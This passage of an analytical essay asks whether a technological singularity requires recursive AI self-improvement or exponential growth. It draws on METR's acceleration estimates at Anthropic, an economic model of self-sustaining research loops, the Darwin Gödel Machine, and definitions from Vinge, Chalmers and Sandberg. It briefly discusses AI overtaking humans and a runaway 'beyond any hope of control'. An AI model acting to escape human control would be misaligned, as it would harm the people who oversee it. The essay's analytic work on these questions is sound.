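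The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted on Slashdot, calls the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The lesson applies to exponential trends in technology as much as to hyperbolic ones. The equation fitted two thousand years of data to within 7 percent, but the fit didn't show which conditions the trend depended on, so it didn't show that the trend would continue.

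The failure is weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will occur. A loop made of AI systems wouldn't depend on how many children people want. It could break down for other reasons, break down too late to matter, or not break down at all. Human population grew about thirtyfold in two thousand years before it stopped following its curve, and a self-improving AI might need less growth than that to become dangerous.

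### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson estimated the size of the world economy over the past two million years and, as Sandberg reports, found that a few exponential modes fitted it better than a hyperbola did. The economy grows at a steady rate within each mode, then much faster when a new mode takes over.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
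| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

A sum of exponentials can look like a hyperbola. While a slow-growing mode is large and a fast-growing one is small, the total grows slowly. The overall growth rate rises as the fast mode catches up, and is steady again once that mode dominates. An observer in the middle of the transition would see growth accelerate and might extrapolate it to infinity, although each mode grows at a constant rate and their sum is finite on every date.

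Hanson suggested that another growth mode might be coming. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next transition would come during this century. If it sped up growth about as much as the last two transitions did, the economy would then double every one to two weeks.

This forecast is based on two transitions, so it is very uncertain. The industrial doubling time is also uncertain. Doubling every 6.3 years means growing nearly 12 percent a year, while the world economy has averaged about 3.5 percent, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Hanson's fit therefore implies that the industrial mode has not fully taken over yet. If it never does, the next doubling time would also be longer.

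Neither past transition required a machine that could improve itself. People domesticated plants and animals, then built factories and engines. Both transitions changed how people produced things and how quickly ideas spread, and each led to faster exponential growth that lasted for many doublings.

Even if AI causes the next transition, it may do so without RSI. In another of Hanson's models, machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. Companies can manufacture them to meet demand, whereas people take about twenty years to grow up. The economy then doubles in months rather than years, and the transition takes a few years if computers keep getting cheaper at about the rate of Moore's law.

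As Sandberg notes, Hanson's model doesn't assume that the growing economy speeds up technological progress. The machines multiply like the steelworks, and their price falls at a rate that the model takes as given. A machine that did any human job but never designed a better machine could therefore produce economic growth far beyond anything in history. Growth could be faster still if the machine also did research, but Hanson's model doesn't include that effect.

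### The law of accelerating returns

The best argument that exponential growth and self-improvement belong together comes from Ray Kurzweil. His law of accelerating returns applies to any process that he regards as evolutionary, including biological evolution and technology. Sandberg summarises the steps:

1. Each stage of the process produces more capable methods, which help to create the next stage. Progress therefore speeds up exponentially.
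2. As a technology becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.
3. Each particular method eventually reaches its limits. A new method then replaces it, and exponential growth continues.

Ordinary engineering strongly supports the first step. A lathe can cut an accurate screw, and a machinist can use that screw to build a more accurate lathe. Engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on older chips. Tools help to make better tools, and if the help is proportional to how good the tools already are, growth is exponential.

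The third step explains how an exponential trend could outlast the methods behind it. Computing moved from mechanical switches to vacuum tubes and then to transistors, and each type had its own limits. But past replacements are only moderate evidence of future ones. The law doesn't identify the next method or show that it will arrive on time. The human population also overcame many limits before its growth slowed.

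It is harder to establish whether progress as a whole is accelerating. Sandberg describes a dispute over a list of turning points in evolution and history that the physicist Theodore Modis collected. Modis fitted the data to a logistic curve, which first rises exponentially and then levels off, and concluded that the growth of complexity was about halfway through. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Critics questioned the method and replied that the data points were not independent. Such lists also tend to include more events from recent times than from the distant past, because people know more about recent events and may consider them more important.

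Hanson's modes also conflict with the second step of the law. If growth within each mode is roughly steady, the last two centuries should not show a continuous rise in the growth rate. Kurzweil could answer that economic output is a poor measure of technology, but he would then need another measure that covers technology as a whole.

### Who or what is the "self"?

Kurzweil's argument supports a connection between exponential growth and self-improvement in a wide sense, where the "self" is the whole of civilisation, including its people, tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge. In the narrow sense, the self is an AI system, or a line of AI systems that each help to build the next. Sandberg lists the two separately. He describes "self improving technology" as better technology that speeds up the development of new technology, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for more intelligent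 systems that improve themselves.

The lathe improves itself only in the wide sense. It makes a part for its successor, but the machinist notices the problem, designs the solution and decides what to build. Without the machinist, the lathe makes no progress. RSI, as defined here, requires an AI system to do at least some of the work, so lathes don't qualify even if their accuracy doubles every year.

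Exponential growth is some evidence of feedback in the wide sense, because feedback produces exponential growth when p is 1. If a technology has grown exponentially for a long time, it is reasonable to look for such feedback. It often exists, though it may be outside the technology. For example, the growing supply of chip researchers came partly from a growing population and economy, which had their own feedback loops.

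The evidence is inconclusive even for the wide sense. In Moravec's first model, computer speed grows exponentially even though faster computers never help anyone do research. People find innovations at a steady rate, and the innovations multiply each other's effects.

The evidence for the narrow sense is much weaker. People who use their tools to build better tools can produce an exponential trend even if none of those tools is an AI. Any part of the trend that predates useful AI must have had another cause, which may still be operating.

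A better test is to ask how growth would change without the AI's contribution. In Moravec's mixed model, progress would slow by 3 percent if computers stopped helping ten years before the singularity, and by 71 percent if they stopped one year before it. The curve would be steeper just before the second interruption, but its slope alone would not show whether computers, extra researchers or extra money had caused the difference.

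Doubling chip density took 18 times as many people in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If better computers were taking over chip research, we would expect that number to have fallen. Computers certainly helped, and without them the increase might have been larger. But their help didn't keep up with the growing difficulty of the work, so chip density kept growing exponentially mainly because more human effort went into it.

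## What measurements of AI progress show

Intelligence has no unit that can be counted the way transistors on a chip can, so it is unclear what doubling it would mean. Researchers instead measure what AI systems can do, and the shape of the resulting curve depends on how they turn performance into numbers.

### The choice of scale

A chess program that gains 50 Elo points every year improves linearly when measured by its rating and exponentially when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent, which grow by 33 percent a year.

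Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about exponential AI progress need a scale on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He thinks no such scale exists for AI. A benchmark can show that one system is better than another, but not how much better.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by the hours skilled people need for it. Using hours as the unit seems to avoid the problem, but Ord compares the measure to the mean time between failures of a machine. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work, and that this chance falls by one percentage point a month.

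| Month | Chance of completing an hour's work | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 13.5 hours |
| 8 | 98% | 34 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 69 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

Reliability rises in a straight line, but the time horizon follows a curve very close to a hyperbola and goes to infinity in month 10. The only change in month 10 is that the model stops making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it disappears in other coordinates.

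Switching to a logarithmic scale affects tests for singular growth less than tests for exponential growth, because a curve that goes to infinity still does so on the same date. By contrast, e^(t²) grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm, t², grows more slowly than any exponential.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, adds about 15 points, so the index is roughly logarithmic in computing power. If a company's scores start to rise twice as fast, the change could be from one exponential to a steeper one, and doesn't by itself suggest growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

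### What three explanations predict

Suppose AI progress on some agreed scale is exponential, or has recently sped up. There are at least three explanations.

One possible explanation for rapid AI progress is that people keep putting more computing power and labor into it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year in recent years. Inputs that grow this quickly could produce exponential progress without any help from AI, and a surge in spending could accelerate progress.

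Another possibility is that AI gives researchers a fixed boost. In Jones's equation, this raises the growth rate only temporarily, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. If the returns ratio r is 1, a tenfold boost eventually makes technology ten times as advanced as it would otherwise be, and growth then returns to its old rate. For algorithms that improve threefold a year, that tenfold gain equals about two extra years of progress.

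The third is that each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, so the growth rate keeps rising.

| Explanation | Growth rate | If people and computing power stopped increasing |
|---|---|---|
| Rising inputs | follows the inputs | falls |
| A fixed boost from AI | rises, then drifts back | falls |
| A boost that keeps growing fast enough | keeps rising | can still rise |

A single year of faster progress is consistent with all three. To tell them apart, researchers need several more years of data or direct evidence of what the AI systems contributed.

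The growth rate of a total can also rise because its parts grow at different rates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts out ten times as large, and the two keep growing 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Their combined revenue then grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second, 6.4-fold in the third and eightfold in the fourth, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it makes up most of the total.

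### Time horizons in November 2026

The latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

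METR's estimate is strong evidence of fast progress at work that matters for AI research, but weaker evidence about the shape of the growth curve. A constant doubling time means exponential growth, which rising inputs could explain without recursive self-improvement. The estimate also depends on which tasks METR uses.

Estimates of AI progress depend heavily on the tasks used to measure it. In January, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks but kept many of the old ones. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. METR had changed the tasks again by the time of its November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so the increase from January's figure doesn't show that progress slowed down.

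The growth rate has also risen before without much help from AI. In METR's data, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown at least tenfold a year since then. AI systems did little AI research in 2024, so a more likely cause is that developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. This source of growth could shrink once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget.

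A longer time horizon does not necessarily mean faster rounds of improvement. Ord points out that the time horizon measures the duration of tasks, while singular growth depends on how quickly the generation time shrinks. A model that can complete a month-long project might finish it in an hour or in three weeks.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

A company's internal records can show more than public benchmarks, because they also cover staff, computing power and how people use AI. METR examined such records at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, until late October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

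METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
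| AECI, other ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If this is right and progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, even without AI. METR calls its estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

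Anthropic's account of an earlier jump supports that caution, because from the chart alone the jump could have been mistaken for the start of an intelligence explosion. Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model in April 2026, scored 5.8 AECI points above its previous trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research and that AI had not helped significantly.

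Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Readers can therefore see why METR thinks progress has sped up, but they have to trust its judgment of how much AI contributed.

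The August version of Anthropic's risk report shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private texts. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

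### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the doubling in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
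2. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, a threefold rise in output from labour alone takes a ninefold rise in labour. The range becomes four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra's guess is about ten.

She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost. Her estimate makes that report more believable, but in making it she assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the two numbers aren't independent evidence that it did.

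Step 3 also distinguishes a fixed boost from a growing one. If Anthropic keeps up its doubled pace for years without adding people or computing power any faster than before, AI must be helping more and more. Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, in which case naively extrapolating a trend about one year old gives superintelligence within a year. The main support for this extrapolation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return had yet appeared that would prevent further acceleration.

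Other estimates of the boost are lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. When the same wording was used for each date, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives reasons to suspect that these answers are too high. People can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work, and a 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

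Code output suggests a larger effect. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied more than a twofold boost to researchers. The result depends on his assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

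### Is the loop self-sustaining?

Faster research doesn't show that the loop can keep accelerating on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, sets out the conditions this would require and compares them with the available data.

The analysis mainly uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms along two paths. They directly make the next idea easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps it find more ideas. The strength of each path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total effect is the sum of the two paths. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without extra people or computing power. This is the same threshold as p = 1.

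As an invented example, suppose the direct elasticity is 0.5, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8 percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.75 percent. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of computing power for experiments cuts the 0.75 to 0.5, the total falls to 0.9 and progress slows. Such a shortage could well occur, since about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

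#### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. The paper calls these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI progress could accelerate in optimising code and proving theorems but stay slow in work where success is hard to check. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though discoveries made by narrow systems might later spread.

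Recursive self-improvement could also happen in spurts if AI speeds up only one necessary part of training, because the other parts would then limit progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

Past algorithmic progress has brought bigger gains in large training runs than in small ones. New algorithms may even add nothing until developers have enough computing power for larger runs, in which case recursive self-improvement on fixed hardware would stall. But researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because computing power was growing and they had little reason to look for others.

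#### The calibration

To apply the condition to real data, the authors rearrange it as a product of three numbers, which must be above 1:

- **The return to research:** the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors set this at 1.
- **The response of capability to better algorithms:** about 6.5, when they measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch index.
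- **The response of research effort to capability:** unknown.

For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would have sustained itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

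The paper estimates that the boost from AI actually grew by about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any boost. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold boost, which is the result of 9 percent growth compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a boost of almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

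A twelvefold boost matches what Cotra says Anthropic staff now report. But the newer internal models behind that report may score well above Opus 4.8, which would spread the boost over more points. A boost to labour also raises research effort by less than it raises labour. On Cotra's assumption that labour counts for half, a twelvefold boost to labour raises research effort only 3.5-fold, or about 8 percent a point over 16 points. The same correction would lower the paper's estimate from 9 percent a point to about 4 percent.

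The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table applies the paper's formula to several estimates listed in the paper, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
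| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent a point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grows fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to 23 percent.

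The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. If the first 12 points raised productivity 1.5-fold and the last four raised it another 2.7-fold, the average would be the same, but each of the last four points would be worth about 25 percent, well above the threshold. The paper suggests that the response has in fact been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In one comparison of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time.

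They conclude that the loops are getting stronger but are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. This is a reasonable best guess about 2025 and early 2026, but the table shows how easily the answer could change. The conclusion also covers only the software loop. Higher revenue already pays for more chips, but they leave such economic loops out of the calibration because they expect them to be slower.

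Two months later, METR found doubled progress, which is compatible with the earlier finding because a loop below the threshold can still speed up research a great deal while companies keep adding people and chips. If companies stopped adding them, it would become clear whether the loop is below the threshold, but no leading company has tried this.

The doubling is still faster than many forecasters expected. In an August 2025 study, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 percent. A tripling is now at the top of METR's plausible range for one company in 2026, although METR's index and effective compute are different measures.

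### Systems that improve themselves

Experiments with small self-improving systems allow a more direct test, because researchers can see exactly what changed in each round. The test for recursive self-improvement in *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) is whether each successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Faster progress alone isn't enough, because if a company runs ten times as many AI agents, improvements may come sooner even though each improvement takes more computation than the last.

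*What Improves, Who Drives It* makes a related distinction between an agent and its "improver", the part of the process that proposes, tests and selects changes. An agent can get better at its tasks for many rounds while the improver stays the same. Three published systems differ in how much they change the improver.

In SPIN, a method Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model trains against its own earlier version. The earlier version answers a set of questions, and the new one learns to tell those answers apart from the ones in the original training data. In the main experiment, four rounds of the same training procedure raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, with gains of 2.7, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2 points. The gains shrank because the model has less to learn from the comparison as its answers get closer to the training data, and nothing once they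 match.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses Gemini language models to improve programs. The models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. One of its discoveries made a calculation used in training Gemini 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve therefore helped speed up the training of the same family of models it runs on.

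AlphaEvolve's 23 percent speedup of one calculation cut training time by only 1 percent, an example of growth that soon reaches a limit. The calculation took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved at most that much. The developers called the gains moderate and said that each round of the loop took months. If every round cut training time by another 1 percent and there were two rounds a year, halving the time would take about 35 years. This discovery alone is far from an intelligence explosion, although AlphaEvolve could find larger savings elsewhere.

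The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to improving its own ability to improve itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a simple coding agent, a language model with a few tools, and let it edit its own program. They tested each new version on programming problems, kept the working ones in an archive, and chose versions from the archive to modify further. Because the agent was itself made of code, a version that was better at editing code could also be better at making the next change to itself.

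After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems in a test based on real software bugs, up from 20 percent. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agent had modified itself to have better tools for viewing and editing files, and to produce several solutions and pick the best one. The size of the gain depends on how it is measured, since on the first test the percentage of problems solved rose 2.5-fold while the odds of success rose fourfold.

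The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It improved too, but by less, and its gains tapered off sooner. This comparison is the best evidence among the three systems that self-improvement made further improvement easier. The evidence covers only the code around the language model, because the model itself stayed the same. An agent can make better use of a fixed model by rewriting its own tools, but Ord expects those gains to run out, and 80 rounds were too few to show where.

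## What the definitions of the singularity require

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself for 80 rounds, and the time horizons METR measures are growing exponentially. Whether either result brings a singularity closer depends on the definition, and writers have proposed at least nine. Some require recursive self-improvement (RSI) and some require exponential growth, but Vinge's definition, which made the word popular, seems to require neither.

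### Vinge's two essences

In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicts a change as great as the rise of human life on Earth. Its cause will be the creation "of entities with greater than human intelligence", and he lists four ways this could happen:

- Computers "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman intelligence.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
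- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

The biological route needs no AI at all. One generation of enhanced people would meet the definition even if no machine ever designed anything.

Vinge uses the steady improvement of computer hardware to date the event, and says he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. This trend can't be part of the event's definition, because he says that only the first three routes to the event depend on hardware.

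Vinge doesn't think exponential hardware growth is sufficient for the Singularity. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, he described how it might fail to happen (Vinge, 2005). The best possible software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware performance. If hardware performance then doubled every two years, software would improve by the same fixed amount every two years, and might never become good enough to bring about the Singularity.

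In the essay, Vinge identifies the essence of the Singularity in two different ways. He writes in one place that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". In another, he describes a future of very powerful hardware in which nothing wakes up, and says it would lack "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". Vinge (1993) kept both remarks when he revised the essay for the magazine *Whole Earth Review* under the title *Technological Singularity*.

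They come apart if engineers build one superhuman machine and it never helps to build another. That world has superhumanity but no runaway.

The structure of Vinge's essay favours defining the singularity as the creation of superhuman intelligence. He writes "this event" when he predicts the date, asks about the consequences, and proposes the name "singularity". The event he dates is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He counts faster progress, and still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", among its consequences. He apparently expects the runaway to follow so reliably that he can use it as another name for the event, but this is a causal claim that could be false.

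There is some evidence for the other reading, in which a runaway is part of the definition. Vinge expects the Singularity to be faster than any earlier technical revolution because it "involves an intellectual runaway". By 2005 he had separated the change from its speed more clearly. He described the change as "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans", then asked how long the transition would take. It takes perhaps less than 100 hours in a hard takeoff and years in a soft one, where people may disagree about when it began and ended. Both count as the Singularity, so the definition doesn't require a particular speed.

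Vinge also calls the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He probably uses "exponential" to mean very fast, because the growth he describes isn't exponential. If each generation brings the same percentage gain in less time than the last, the growth rate keeps rising, whereas exponential growth has a constant rate.

He used the name by analogy with mathematics, without meaning an infinity. In the 2005 talk he explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The graph of a number's absolute value, for example, has a sharp corner at zero but stays finite.

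### Von Neumann's "normal progress"

Ulam's 1958 obituary of John von Neumann used the word earlier, in a single sentence about a conversation. The conversation was about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

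The sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines, although Ulam discusses von Neumann's work on computers and automata elsewhere in the obituary. Vinge concluded that von Neumann was thinking of "normal progress", not superhuman intellect. Vinge thought that progress without superhumanity would produce a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. By Vinge's definition, then, human engineers could keep technology growing exponentially for centuries without a Singularity.

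Ulam's sentence requires acceleration, but not necessarily exponential growth. If the level of technology is 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in successive years, the yearly gain rises from 3 to 9 while the yearly growth rate falls from 300% to 56%. Many people would call that ever accelerating progress.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, unlike a hyperbola, which simply goes to infinity. Ulam doesn't explain whether von Neumann meant this or was using "essential" in its ordinary sense, so we can't infer a growth law from the phrase.

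### Three ways to sort the meanings

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever more rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, which he adopts, an intelligence explosion occurs through the recursive mechanism that Good described. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense doesn't require an infinity or even a speed explosion.

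In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky sorted the field into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so it gets faster | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict when AI will arrive |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about what comes afterwards |
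| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress surges to superintelligence |

He argues that the core claims support each other. If technology advances faster, people will be able to improve on human intelligence sooner. Smarter minds can then develop better technology, and a world shaped by such minds will be hard to picture in advance. This support is causal rather than logical, since any one of the claims could be true and the others false.

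The strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 assumes that a world of superhuman minds is predictable, which the event-horizon school denies. They also assume that those minds won't speed up chip design, which the intelligence-explosion school denies. And if the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict a surge to superintelligence. A writer who defends "the singularity" with the best argument from each school may therefore hold an inconsistent position.

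Yudkowsky adds that an intelligence explosion need not follow "a smooth exponential pathway". So only one school includes exponential growth in its strong claim, and that school doesn't mention AI that improves itself.

Sandberg's list is the longest:

- **Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, along with the economy and social change.
- **Self-improving technology:** better technology speeds up the development of new technology.
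- **Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- **Superintelligence:** smarter-than-human intelligence emerges.
- **Prediction horizon:** rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict.
- **Phase transition:** the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example because artificial intelligences succeed humanity.
- **Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection brings larger payoffs but also instability, which ends in a crisis.
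- **Inflexion point:** growth on an S-shaped curve stops accelerating and starts to slow.
- **Infinite progress:** the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time.

Sandberg says that some of these meanings may imply each other and others only tend to occur together. He doesn't work through the pairs, but several are straightforward. An intelligence explosion among AI systems implies self-improving technology, because AI systems are technology. Technology that reaches infinity on a finite date must outgrow every exponential before then. The same field can't have both infinite progress and an inflexion point, because progress that goes to infinity never starts to slow.

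The two ideas people most often conflate are superintelligence and accelerating change, but neither implies the other. Human engineers can sustain an exponential trend for decades without producing a superintelligence, and machines can become superintelligent without any acceleration.

### Overtaking people at a steady pace

Sandberg calls this last case a linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises in a straight line. Suppose nearly everyone scores between 80 and 120 on some scale, and the best machine starts at 0 and gains 2 points a year. After 60 years it overtakes the most capable people. After 120 years it scores 240, twice their score, and its growth rate has fallen below 1 percent a year.

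The takeover could still come as a surprise. Sandberg, crediting Yudkowsky, explains that people notice differences near the human level much more easily than differences far below it. The machine in the example improves at a constant pace, but it looks hopeless for 40 years and then crosses the whole human range in 20.

A critic could object to the scale, since linear progress on one scale is exponential on another. Sandberg models the machine's apparent intelligence as an exponential. The example is more robust if the machine stops improving when it reaches 240. The superintelligence then still exists, but its growth has ended, so that growth is not exponential on any scale that ranks the scores in the same order and gives each a finite value.

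The example doesn't require recursive self-improvement either, because no machine has to help build a better one. Human engineers could do all the research and then use the finished machine only for medicine, perhaps because the law forbids AI systems to work on AI.

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of AI agents working together, and recursive improvement. Only the last is recursive by definition, though they expect several could operate at once. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, says that even a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement. It reports that Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion, now thinks that ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce large enough leaps to pre-empt it.

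Any superintelligence that companies build will probably involve some recursive self-improvement, because AI systems already contribute to AI research. But that wouldn't make recursive self-improvement part of the definition of the singularity, just as needing electricity wouldn't make electricity part of it.

Vinge and Chalmers also disagree about what counts as superhuman. Vinge's "weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster, which he calls a form of superintelligence. His "strong superhumanity" requires a better mind, and he doubts that speed alone would produce one, since a thousand years of thought might not give a dog any human insight. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, so he would class a human-level mind as human-level AI even if it ran a million times faster.

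### What each definition requires

The table applies the same two tests to the main definitions. The last column gives the example that settles at least one of the answers in each row.

| Definition | Requires RSI? | Requires exponential or faster growth? | Deciding case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence | No | No | People build a superintelligence, and nobody improves it further |
| Intellectual runaway | No, but some kind of mind must improve itself | No | People with brain implants design better implants, in equal steps that get slightly shorter |
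| Intelligence explosion (core sense) | Yes, by definition | No | Each machine beats the last by the same number of points |
| Self-improving technology | No | No | Lathes help to make better lathes, with shrinking percentage gains |
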